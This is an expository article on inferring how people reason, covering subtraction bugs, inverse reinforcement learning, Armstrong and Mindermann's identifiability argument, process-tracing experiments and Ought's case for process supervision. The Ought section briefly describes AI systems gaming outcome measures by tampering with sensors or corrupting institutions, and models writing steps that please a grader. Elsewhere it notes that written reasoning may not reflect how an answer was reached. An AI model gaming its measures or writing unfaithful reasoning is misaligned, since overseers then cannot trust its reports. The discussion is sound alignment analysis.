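# Learning How People Reason from Their Reasoning Traces, and Using It to Make AI Reasoning Inspectable

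## Learning how people reason, not only what they answer

Researchers in psychology, education and artificial intelligence have long tried to recover the cognitive process, or sequence of mental steps, by which a person gets from a problem to an answer. This interests people who build AI systems because if a system reached its answers by steps that people understand, and wrote those steps down, a person could catch a mistake before acting on the answer. Work towards this draws on recordings of people thinking aloud, statistical methods for inferring goals from behaviour, experiments that split hard tasks into small ones, and the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots.

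School subtraction shows why an answer is a poor guide to the process behind it. A pupil works out 62 − 37 and writes 35 instead of 25. The pupil may have taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column, getting 7 − 2 = 5 and 6 − 3 = 3. Or the pupil may have borrowed ten for the units column, getting 12 − 7 = 5, and then forgotten to reduce the 6 in the tens column, again getting 6 − 3 = 3. A teacher can't tell from 35 alone which mistake the pupil made, but can find out by setting 60 − 37, where the first mistake gives 37 and the second gives 33.

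When the bottom units digit is larger than the top one by d, taking the smaller digit from the larger gives d in the units column, and borrowing gives 10 − d. The tens column is the same either way, so the two procedures agree only when d is 5. A teacher who knows this can tell them apart by picking a problem with any other value of d. A problem that needs no borrowing, such as 68 − 37, doesn't help, because both pupils get it right.

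Real pupils make both errors. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) lists them among the subtraction "bugs" observed in several thousand pupils' tests. A bug is a precisely defined faulty variation on the correct procedure, so it can be used to predict both which problems a pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. Brown and VanLehn accepted that a bug existed only once it generated the answers to a whole test. This demanding standard is necessary because different bugs can produce the same answer to a single problem. For example, their list also includes pupils who write down the bottom digit whenever the top one is zero, and such a pupil would also answer 60 − 37 with 37. Only the earlier problem, which that pupil gets right, rules this bug out.

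Brown and VanLehn also tried to explain where bugs come from. In their theory, a pupil with an incomplete procedure gets stuck and improvises a repair. The smaller-from-larger pupil has no rule for borrowing, meets a column whose top digit is too small, and swaps the digits to continue. The pupil who borrows without reducing lacks only the reducing step and never gets stuck. Two children who both wrote 35 may therefore need different lessons. Brown and VanLehn acknowledged that richer models might better capture what a student is thinking while inventing a repair.

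### From answers to traces

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a pupil whose case shows what a teacher can miss by looking only at answers. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units digit. For much of the school year, his teacher thought his errors were random. In a word problem about a car journey, he correctly saw that he had to add 2975 and 1828, but he made the same mistake and answered 3191. He had done the sum on a scratch sheet, so the teacher saw only the wrong total and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

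The same researchers built a game, BUGGY, in which a computer simulates a pupil with a hidden bug and teachers set it problems until they think they have found the bug. One team saw that 17 + 5 gave 13 and decided that the pupil was adding the carried 1 back into the column it came from (7 + 5 is 12, so the pupil writes 2 + 1 = 3, then brings down the 1 from 17). The team tried a few similar sums, and the answers matched this rule. Then the program answered 21 + 39 with 15, but the team's rule gives 51. The answers fit a pupil who adds all the digits together.

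Choosing better problems helps only to a limited extent. According to *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, which compared error-pattern diagnosis with clinical analysis of children's mathematics, the subtraction programs of that period used only answers and could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed.

The obvious remedy is to look at more than the answer. A reasoning trace is any record of the steps taken to reach it, and written working is the most familiar kind. Psychologists also record people saying their thoughts while they solve a problem (a think-aloud protocol) and log what people click on or look up before deciding (process tracing). The text that a language model writes before its answer is also a trace. The 1977 report by Brown and colleagues already contained a design for a program that would reconstruct a student's strategy and plans from a record of their problem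 solving. But traces can be inaccurate, because people leave out steps they took and sometimes, to make the answer look better, add steps they did not take.

Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026), in *MalruleLib*, measured how much written working helps language models predict a pupil's answers. They turned 101 documented faulty procedures, such as borrowing in subtraction without reducing the digit borrowed from, into small programs that make the same mistake consistently. They then showed nine models one mistake by a simulated pupil and asked them to predict that pupil's answer to a differently worded problem. The models were right 40.5% of the time on average when they saw only the wrong answer, and 46.5% when they also saw the steps, although one small model did worse with the steps. The gain of six points is modest, and the conditions were favourable because a program had produced both the working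 and the answer. The working was therefore certain to show the real process, whereas a child's working may not.

### The vocabulary of policies, rewards and models

AI researchers describe how someone reasons or acts with a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the subtraction example, when the top digit in a column is too small, the pupil might swap the digits, borrow properly, borrow without reducing the next column, or give up. A pupil who swaps the digits nine times in ten and otherwise borrows properly has a policy, even if they can't put it into words.

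A *reward function* is a rule that scores actions or steps. It can represent what a pupil cares about, such as a point for each correct digit minus a little for each extra pen stroke, or what an engineer wants from a machine. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the engineer fixes the reward function and adjusts the system until its actions score well. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the researcher observes behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. A pupil who swaps digits may value speed over accuracy, or may want the right answer and believe that swapping gives it. The written work is the same in both cases, and there are theoretical limits on how well anyone can use behaviour to tell such cases apart.

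A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions one after another. *Supervised fine-tuning* is further training to reproduce a chosen set of example texts, such as worked solutions. A *chain of thought* is the text the model writes before its answer, which looks much like a student's working. Fine-tuning on worked solutions makes the model more likely to write such text, but does not by itself ensure that the model uses the text to reach its answer.

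### Three routes from human reasoning to AI

One way to teach a machine how people reason is to **infer the process** from what people do. The bug-finding programs did this for subtraction, and inverse reinforcement learning does it for goals. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) use language models to find pupils' misconceptions. One model takes a wrong answer and proposes the misconception behind it. Another takes the question and the proposed misconception, and works the problem as a pupil who held it would. If the simulated pupil gives the original wrong answer, the example gets more weight in the next round of training. For instance, a pupil who says the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 17 may believe that the range is just the largest number, and a simulated pupil with that belief also answers 17.

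The training improved performance by 15% at inferring misconceptions that expert educators had labelled. However, the check confirms only that a misconception is enough to produce an answer. Both subtraction bugs produce 35, so the check can't determine which one led to that answer.

Researchers can also train a model to **imitate recorded thoughts** instead of inferring them. They collect think-aloud protocols or worked solutions and fine-tune the model to write similar text. Much of the appeal is that this requires no theory of what went on in the person's head, but the model won't learn whatever the recording left out. Ross and Andreas also use a version of this, but their models learn from faulty reasoning that a language model wrote rather than from children's own words. Examples may convey a procedure better than descriptions do. When Chen and colleagues described a faulty rule in plain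 language and asked the models to apply it, accuracy was only 32.3%, well below the models' accuracy when given a single worked mistake.

The remaining route is to **split the task into steps that people understand** and train or check the machine on each step. Doing a hard reasoning task as many small, mostly independent subtasks is called factored cognition, and experimenters have tried it with both people and machines. This route does not require discovering how people really think. Column subtraction already works this way. People designed it, schools teach it, and anyone who knows it can check a line of someone else's working, regardless of how a person who is quick at sums does them mentally.

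### Ought's case for supervising process

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* makes the argument for building AI by the splitting route especially plainly. The research organisation Ought published it in April 2022, while building an AI research assistant called Elicit. Ought placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, engineers train a system as a whole and supervise only its final results (outcome supervision). At the other, they build the system from a breakdown of the task that people can follow, and supervise the reasoning steps directly (process supervision).

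A system's structure can make it look as if it belongs at the process end when it does not. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level without human data, has one network that represents the position, one that predicts how an action changes it, and one that predicts how the game will go. But training tunes all three together to maximise reward, so, as Ought pointed out, none of them need correspond to anything a person would recognise as the position or the rules of the game.

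People do often trust a result because of how somebody arrived at it. Ought's examples include the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, without a record of similar telescopes to go by. The example closest to Ought's own business was the review of scientific literature. Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt them. Ought proposed roughly this:

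1. Pin down the question: which kind of iron, which benefits, and how the findings will bear on the decision.
2. Search for candidate papers.
3. For each paper, ask whether it addresses the question in people similar to the reader, whether it is a randomised controlled trial or a pooled analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is tolerable.
4. Throw out every paper that fails on any of these.
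5. If some papers remain, combine them into an answer that explains the evidence.
6. If none remain, relax the question and search again.

Ought called this process far from great, and it does have flaws, such as discarding every observational study in step 3. But a reader can see that flaw, object to it and change the step, which is hardly possible with a system that takes in a question and returns "yes, take the iron". Each step is also small enough for a person to demonstrate or grade, so a model can learn it from human examples and feedback. Ought regarded breaking long tasks into short, independently meaningful ones as the fundamental problem in building such a system, and thought the system might eventually do some of this itself.

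One of the two benefits Ought claimed for this approach is that it should help with tasks where outcome data are expensive or impossible to get. An engineer can quickly measure whether a video kept people watching, but training a system on the thirty-year effects of policies would mean waiting thirty years for each score, which is impractical. Ought feared that AI trained on outcomes would become good at engagement and short-run persuasion well before it became good at long-range forecasting, policy and research on making AI safe.

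The other claimed benefit is that the system has less opportunity to game its measures. An outcome measure is usually a proxy, which cannot fully distinguish what seems good from what is good. A sufficiently capable system may find it easier to raise its score by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the job. If the designers understand what each component is for, and chose it because they had reasons to think it would do that job well, they don't need to rely on a final score. This argument seems right for the system as a whole but weaker for any single step, because a person who grades a step is also giving a score, and a model can learn to write steps that please the grader. Ought itself granted that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, since training adjusts their inner workings to improve the performance of the whole network.

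One reader of the post doubted the safety argument on other grounds, arguing that a human-written program with thousands of lines can be harder to predict than an equally capable system whose training objective and environment are known. Scarce human attention might therefore be better used to specify the outcome more carefully. The iron example is too small to answer this, because its six steps are easy to inspect and six thousand might not be.

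Ought judged that process-based systems were ahead at the time, because most systems in the world used little machine learning, and those that did used it for small, fairly interpretable steps within a larger system. Within machine learning, however, Ought wrote that "the history of machine learning is the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, but end-to-end training replaced them, and by 2022 the structured systems were much worse on standard benchmarks. Engineers start by dividing a system into parts, then tune all the parts to improve overall performance. Performance improves, but eventually nobody can interpret the parts on their own. For example, a question-answering system might have separate components for writing search queries, extracting passages and summarising them, each trained on human demonstrations.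 If the engineers then let the query-writer learn whatever queries lead to highly rated answers, as WebGPT did, the system has already moved partly towards an outcome-based approach.

Ought hoped that one part of a process-based system might review proposed changes and reject those that would blur another part's role, but conceded that this would be more fragile than end-to-end training. A commenter under the post asked why the people maintaining a system would install such a rule while under pressure to improve its results, and thought modular systems were more likely to survive because general-purpose parts are easy to reuse. Another commenter had a more basic worry that nobody had the right processes to give the models.

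The first question is whether anyone can use people's choices, words or written working to recover how they reason. Subtraction is about as easy a case as exists, because it has a known correct procedure and a teacher can set as many test problems as needed, yet programs that used answers alone failed on about half the children. The second question is whether engineers can train a machine to follow a recovered or designed process, and how much performance this sacrifices compared with training on results. The third is whether the steps a machine writes out produce its answer, since a model can write that it borrowed ten and reduced the 6 to a 5 but have reached 25 in some other way.

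## What theory says can be inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the most developed mathematical theory for inferring what people want from what they do. It also bears on how people reason, because an observer who sees only behaviour has to guess at their goals and their reasoning together, as with the pupil who swaps digits.

### The problem and its trivial solutions

IRL researchers usually describe a person's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the person can be in, the actions they can take, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. A reward function R scores each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Someone who passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, and an optimal policy maximises the expected value of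 this sum.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Let V(s) be the expected sum of rewards from state s for someone who keeps following the policy. The policy is optimal if, in every state, the action it picks leads to next states with an average V at least as high as any other action would give. The current state's reward can be left out of this comparison because it is the same whatever the person does next (Oh, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, university lecture slides).

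Suppose a woman leaving work each day can go to a café or a library, and her day ends at whichever she chooses. She always goes to the café. If she is maximising her reward R, this implies only that R(café) is at least R(library). Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this condition, as do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0. A reward of zero everywhere solves every inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem, because it makes every action equally good (McGill University lecture slides, 2024). Requiring the café to be strictly better rules out the zero solution but leaves infinitely many others.

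The woman's reward function is therefore not identifiable, meaning that no amount of watching her could distinguish it from the others that fit her behaviour. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to choose, but the criterion comes from the researcher rather than from the woman's behaviour.

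### Noisy choices

Real people sometimes turn right. Most IRL methods therefore assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the most popular version, which Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call Boltzmann-rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking it. For a single choice between A and B this becomes

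P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔr))

where Δr is the reward for A minus the reward for B, and β measures how closely choices follow rewards. When β is 0 the person might as well toss a coin, and as β grows they come to pick the better option every time.

Suppose someone chooses A 88% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives βΔr = ln(0.88/0.12), which is about 2. The choices determine the product βΔr, but not β or Δr separately.

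| Δr | β | Chance of A | The person this describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | Likes A somewhat more and chooses fairly carefully |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | Likes A a lot more and chooses less carefully |
| −1 | −2 | 88% | Likes B more and reliably picks what they like less |

Raising the stakes does not help distinguish the three descriptions. If an experimenter doubles both rewards, all three predict that the person will choose A 98% of the time. Whether Δr is 1 or 2 matters little, because reward has no natural unit and a machine that helped this person get A would be right either way. But if Δr is −1, that machine would be giving them the option they like less.

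A Bayesian observer handles this by giving each explanation a prior probability and updating it on the choices:

P(Δr, β | choices) ∝ P(choices | Δr, β) × P(Δr, β)

Suppose the observer sees 25 choices, of which 22 are A. This is evidence against Δr = 1 with β = 1, which predicts A only 73% of the time. The record is about five times as likely under an explanation that predicts A 88% of the time. But the three explanations in the table give the same probability to any record of choices, so more data can't change their relative odds. An observer who starts out thinking the contrary person is a hundred times less likely than the careful one will still think so after a million choices. In practice, researchers usually rule out the contrary person before seeing any data by considering only values of β from zero upwards.

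*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, traces the Bayesian approach to Ramachandran and Amir (2007). Ramachandran and Amir also found that Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule is equivalent to picking the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards of zero in most places, so that rule also relied on a prior, though an unstated one.

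The other 12% of choices also have more than one possible explanation. Ramachandran and Amir treated them as errors. Economists derive the same formula for people who make no errors but respond to things the researcher can't see, such as a friend waiting in the library. The two accounts can give identical probabilities for a single choice, although only the first describes a person who reasons badly.

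### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

The contrary chooser is one case of a general problem, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) set out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, bias and error. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π perfectly, and so can predict what the person would do in every situation.

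Even then, any reward function is compatible with any policy π, because one possible planner returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Take the pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. A teacher would probably say that the pupil wants the right answer and has no rule for borrowing. Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions supply three other explanations:

- The pupil wants nothing and subtracts this way regardless.
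- The pupil wants to write exactly the digits they do write, and plans perfectly.
- The pupil hates writing exactly those digits, and always does what they hate most.

Another explanation reverses the teacher's, so that the pupil wants wrong answers but has a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever the pupil wants. All of these explanations predict the same digits on every problem. A teacher can set 60 − 37 to tell two subtraction bugs apart because the bugs are different policies, but these explanations all describe the same policy.

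A machine that acted on the wrong account could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a machine does without knowing which account is right, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

These explanations look contrived, and an obvious response is to prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this doesn't work. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Their argument runs as follows:

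1. Anyone who has a program for a compatible pair (p, R) can get π by adding a short instruction to apply p to R. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than π.
2. A short instruction also turns π into each of the three odd explanations. So each of these is about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. Another short instruction flips the sign of both the planner and the reward. So the teacher's explanation and its mirror image are about equally simple.
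4. The teacher's explanation contains information that π does not, so it is more complex than the odd ones.

Steps 1 and 2 hold if the programming language can express those instructions briefly. This has to be assumed, because someone could design a language in which the teacher's explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. The assumption seems fair, because instructions like "apply this function" and "pick the largest" take a line or two in any ordinary language.

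Step 3 is correct about length but settles less about probability. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation ten bits longer than another is about a thousand times less likely. Two explanations of "comparable" complexity can therefore have very different probabilities. However, nothing in the argument shows that the sensible explanation is the shorter one, since code that picks the smallest number is as short as code that picks the largest.

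Armstrong and Mindermann offer step 4 only as a conjecture. They point to anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes what that person will pay for goods. A full account of someone's biases has to specify how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds in response to arguments, so any account has to settle questions that behaviour leaves open. The conjecture is plausible, but proving it would require a definition of a reasonable explanation, and a good enough definition would probably solve the original problem. If the conjecture is false, the teacher's explanation might be about as simple as the odd ones, and the choice between them would depend on a difference of a few bits in program length.

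Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help rule out the explanation that the pupil wants nothing, because the planner in that explanation never needs to use the reward. A rule that the planner and the reward must be about equally complex would exclude all three odd explanations, but it would allow hybrids in which the person is indifferent in half of all situations and a perfect maximiser in the other half.

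People still judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope a small set will be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

### Assuming a model of human error

One way to supply such assumptions is to write down the mistakes people are known to make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds false beliefs and temptation into the planner. It models temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (worth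 $3.23), so they plan to wait for the larger sum and then take the smaller one when day 30 comes.

Their simulated people walk around a small map looking for somewhere to eat. A naive walker takes the shortest route to the vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way, and gives in and eats there. A sophisticated walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A program infers from the routes what the walker likes, which places they believe are open, how steeply they discount future rewards, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are naive or sophisticated.

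In one test, the walker ended up at the donut shop on two trips and took the long route to the café on a third. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the walker prefers donuts and can explain the third trip only as chance. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café, and 54% of the 50 people who saw the same trips agreed.

The program can therefore reach a conclusion that a count of visits would miss, but the evidence for this is weak. The human figure had a margin of error of seven points, so it is consistent with an even split. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the program shares their assumptions, which may be wrong. The routes remained ambiguous too, because when participants did not know whether the walker had accurate information about the shops, they tended to explain the routes by false beliefs or a liking for one particular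 branch more than by temptation.

Chan and colleagues simulated people with known biases and tried to infer their rewards from their behaviour. An observer who treated a biased person's errors as random noise could end up further from the truth than one who simply kept to the prior. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still worked much better than assuming noise.

More surprisingly, a biased person can reveal more about what they want than a perfect planner can, if the observer models the bias correctly. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they wanted, and watching them removed less than 1% of the observer's uncertainty. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them removed about half. Similarly,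 an observer who already knows β can work out the size of Δr from the person who chooses A 88% of the time, but not from a perfect chooser, who would pick A every time whether Δr was 0.1 or 10.

### Learning the errors from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so one approach is to learn the planner too. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner and then searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that this is impossible without assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's rewards on some of the tasks.

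They tested this on simulated people in small grid worlds, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. They scored each inferred reward function by planning optimally with it and measuring what share of the greatest possible true reward the plan obtained. Averaged over twelve kinds of simulated person, the plans obtained 67% when the inference assumed an optimal planner and 80% when it assumed a noisy one. They obtained about 90% when the planner was learned from tasks with known rewards. Without any known rewards, they obtained about 86% when a network began as an optimal planner and then adapted to the data.

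When they removed that starting point and trained the planner and rewards together from scratch, the score fell to 3%. Yet for the simulated people whose results they broke down, this version best predicted what the person would do when the walls of the grid moved. For an optimal person, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, against 64% for the version with the sensible starting point. This working system shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that a model can predict behaviour well and still be useless as a guide to what the person wants.

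A learned planner can also do worse than an exact planning algorithm. When the simulated person chose optimally, an exact algorithm used in place of the network obtained 98% of the possible reward, while the learned planners obtained around 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the time being, this loss outweighed the benefit of flexibility. But the exact algorithm obtained only 9% when the person's choices were noisy, so it is better only when its assumptions match how the person plans. All the demonstrators were simulated, and real people may well plan differently from one task to the next.

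### Identifying assumptions from economics

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice have worked on the same problem for decades. They use sequences of decisions to infer what people value, then predict how people would behave under conditions nobody has yet observed. For example, they predict how Danish drivers would respond to a lower tax on new cars. Rawat and Rust use this work to set out exactly what can be identified from choices.

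Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, the log of the ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference in their values. With ten states and two actions in each, behaviour therefore gives ten numbers, while a full reward table has twenty. One reward table that always fits the behaviour scores each action by the log of the probability that the person takes it. For the person who chooses A 88% of the time, this gives −0.13 for A and −2.12 for B, a difference of about 2.

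For a single choice this is a reasonable answer. Over a sequence of choices it mixes what the person enjoys now with what they expect later. For any function h of the state, a researcher can add γ times the expected next value of h to the reward and subtract the current value of h without changing the person's optimal behaviour. The original and altered reward functions can lead to different behaviour only when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust give the example of a driverless car whose reward function, learned in a city, includes facts about city traffic. The car may drive well in the city but fail in the countryside.

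They describe several assumptions that remove this ambiguity. A researcher can fix the reward for one action in every state, as Lee and colleagues did when they set the reward for quitting to zero in a study of people reading serialised fiction. A researcher can instead fix the reward and infer beliefs. Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving in, and estimated what the players believed about where to serve. Observing the same person in two environments that work differently enough can also identify rewards, up to a constant.

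These assumptions help less with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Setting the reward for quitting to zero doesn't exclude a contrary reader, because zero with its sign flipped is still zero. Adding a second environment doesn't either, because someone who minimises the opposite of a reward behaves, in every environment, like someone who maximises the reward. The tennis study excludes contrary players only by assuming that players want to win. The others already assume that people maximise their rewards, apart from noise. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that identifying assumptions are hard to verify, and that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people whose rationality is limited.

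### Describing the decision process

Most of these methods infer a goal and reduce reasoning to a few numbers, such as β or k. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) proposed a general framework that can be used to learn the decision process itself. It divides this process into a recognition policy, which turns what a person observes into an internal state such as a belief, and a decision policy, which turns that state into an action.

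A forward planner generates behaviour from a set of parameters, and an inverse planner finds the parameters that best account for observed behaviour. Together they project a person's behaviour onto the set of behaviours that the model can produce. Researchers fix some parameters as a standard, such as what the person ought to be aiming for, and learn the others. Ordinary IRL is the special case in which they learn the reward. In their example, Jarrett and colleagues include parameters for how flexible a person's decisions are, how well the person tolerates surprise and how optimistic the person's beliefs are.

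Suppose two doctors read a worrying test result and neither treats the patient. One hardly changes her mind about the illness, while the other changes her mind but is slow to act on it. A researcher whose method assumes accurate beliefs would conclude that both place a low value on treatment. The framework can represent the difference, but the researcher must still decide in advance what the doctors want, and needs cases in which they would act differently. A projection also always returns an answer, so if a doctor follows a rule that the model can't express, the researcher will get the nearest rule it can express, which may describe her reasoning badly.

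### What richer traces could add

Even a correct planner would not tell us which mental steps a person took, because it only specifies which actions follow from which goals. One pupil might work out 62 − 37 by borrowing and another by counting up from 37. If both get every problem right, their answers can't show which method each one uses, whatever problems we set, but a written borrowing mark or a muttered "thirty-eight, thirty-nine" might.

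Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which such evidence would reveal a goal as well. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. Someone who could see that Alice's estimate came from the cards would conclude that she wants the money.

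That conclusion depends on knowing which part of her thinking is the estimate of winning. In a computer program, an observer might rely on variable names, though these can mislead, and a brain has no such labels.

Recordings of speech, eye movements or clicks raise a similar difficulty, because an observer needs a theory to interpret them. Suppose an observer thinks Alice is equally likely to want money or to want to lose, and then learns that she studied the cards for a long time before calling. If players who want money do this 90% of the time and players who want to lose do it 30% of the time, the odds become three to one in favour of money. But these percentages come from a theory of how players' motives affect how long they study the cards. Experimenters who infer planning strategies from clicks need a theory too, as do researchers who apply IRL to written solutions.

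Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also applies to the recordings. Looking at a card and saying a sentence are both actions, so for any reward function there is a planner that produces exactly the recorded looks and sentences. A trace is useful when the assumptions that link it to thought are easier to defend or test than those that link choices to goals. An observer can fairly safely assume that a pupil who writes a small 1 beside the 2 in 62 is borrowing. If Alice says she has the better hand, the observer has to assume that she believes it, that it is the reason she called, and that she isn't saying it for Bob's benefit.

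## Experiments that infer strategies from people's actions

Someone who watches Alice study her cards still needs a theory to interpret what she looks at. Psychologists can simplify that theory by designing a task in which they hide the information a person needs and record each request to see it. They then know what the person looked at and in what order.

### A maze that makes planning visible

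A computer program called Mouselab does this for simple choices. When someone is choosing an apartment, for example, it can hide every rent, size and location until the person clicks on it. Mouselab-MDP extends the idea to planning, where each move affects which moves are possible next. Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*, describe a version in which the player guides a spider through a web with a gain or loss at each of twelve locations:

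1. The screen shows the web but hides the amounts. The three locations nearest the start vary least, and the six at the ends vary most, with gains and losses of up to $48.
2. The player can click on any location to see its amount, for a fee of $1. They can click as often as they like, or not at all.
3. The player picks one of six routes with the arrow keys and collects the amounts at the three locations along it.
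4. The player earns a bonus proportional to those amounts minus the fees.

The record shows each click, what it revealed, when the player stopped looking and which route they took. The clicks can distinguish two players who take the same route for different reasons. One may have checked the ends of the routes until they found a 48, while the other looked at the three nearest locations and guessed. The fee for clicking represents the effort of thinking, and discourages people from clicking on things they would not otherwise have considered.

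This works because the player can't know an amount without clicking on it. Someone planning a real road trip already knows much of the information and can think about a town without leaving a record. Jain and colleagues assume that each click corresponds to one step of mental simulation, but they acknowledge that clicks are an indirect measure and that the method might change how people normally decide. The record also leaves out what the player does with the amounts once they are visible, such as adding them up or comparing two routes.

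### Planning as a series of decisions about thinking

The maze also lets researchers describe planning in the same mathematical terms as any other behaviour. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (He and Lieder, 2024) treats planning as a Markov decision process that takes place in the mind. The states are the person's beliefs, which in the maze are the amounts seen so far. The actions are computations, such as finding out one more amount, plus the action of stopping. Each computation reduces the reward and leads to a new belief. Stopping earns whatever the person can expect from the route that now looks best. A planning strategy is then a policy for choosing among these actions.

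For example, suppose each end location hides −48, −24, 24 or 48 with equal probability, and the amounts elsewhere also average zero. Every route is then worth 0 on average, so a player who chooses without clicking can expect to earn 0. If the player first clicks on an end location, half the time it shows a gain, averaging 36, and they take that route. The other half of the time it shows a loss, and they take a different route worth 0 on average. The click therefore raises the expected reward to 18, or 17 after the fee.

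A click near the start is worth much less. If those locations hide −4, −2, 2 or 4, the same calculation gives 1.5, or 0.5 after the fee. If the first end checked shows 24, a second is still worth checking, because a one in four chance of finding 48, and so gaining another 24, is worth 6 and the fee is 1. Once a 48 appears, no single further click could reveal a better route, so a good strategy for this maze is to check the ends first and stop at the first 48.

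This calculation gives researchers a standard for comparison, but they have to infer people's actual strategies from the clicks.

### Assigning strategies by Bayes' rule

Jain and colleagues built a program for this called the Computational Microscope. It contains 79 planning strategies, each of which gives a probability to every possible click, and it looks for the strategies that best account for a player's record.

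Suppose there were only two strategies. A far-sighted player clicks on an end 80% of the time and on a near location 10% of the time, while a near-sighted player does the reverse. Both do something else the remaining 10% of the time. We see a player click on two ends and then on a near location.

| Click | Probability if far-sighted | Probability if near-sighted | Odds in favour of far-sighted so far |
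|---|---|---|---|
| An end | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 to 1 |
| Another end | 0.8 | 0.1 | 64 to 1 |
| A near location | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 to 1 |

If the two strategies were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the player is far-sighted is now 8/9, or 89%.

The Microscope also uses the player's other trials, because people tend to repeat a strategy. Suppose we know that this player was near-sighted on the previous trial, and that players keep the same strategy 90% of the time. The odds before the first click are then 9 to 1 against far-sighted, and the three clicks only bring them to 9 to 8 against. But if the player clicks on three ends in the next trial, they have almost certainly switched by then. Without the clicks from this trial, the switch is equally likely to have happened on either trial, so those clicks bring the odds that the player had already switched back to about 8 to 1 in favor.

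The real program does the same with more strategies and finer distinctions. It describes each possible click by 51 features, such as how many steps ahead the click lets the player look, and each strategy has its own weights for these features. The noisy-choice formula turns each click's weighted score into a probability. The program then finds the most probable sequence of strategies across all of a player's trials, assuming the player uses exactly one strategy in each trial.

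In the maze described above, the Microscope assigned about half of all trials to strategies in which people first look for the best end and then check little or nothing else. In 13% of trials, people did no planning. At first, players who received no feedback on their planning most often checked very little or only the nearest locations, but with practice far-sighted strategies became more common than these. From winnings alone, researchers could tell that people improved, but not that they did so by starting from the other end of the maze.

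The strategies fit the clicks reasonably well. The average click had a probability of 0.38 under the player's best-fitting strategy and 0.10 under random clicking. We should not expect a figure near 1, because a strategy that checks six ends in any order gives each only a one in six chance of being first. However, random clicking is an easy baseline to beat, and the program selected each best-fitting strategy using the same clicks that were used to measure its fit.

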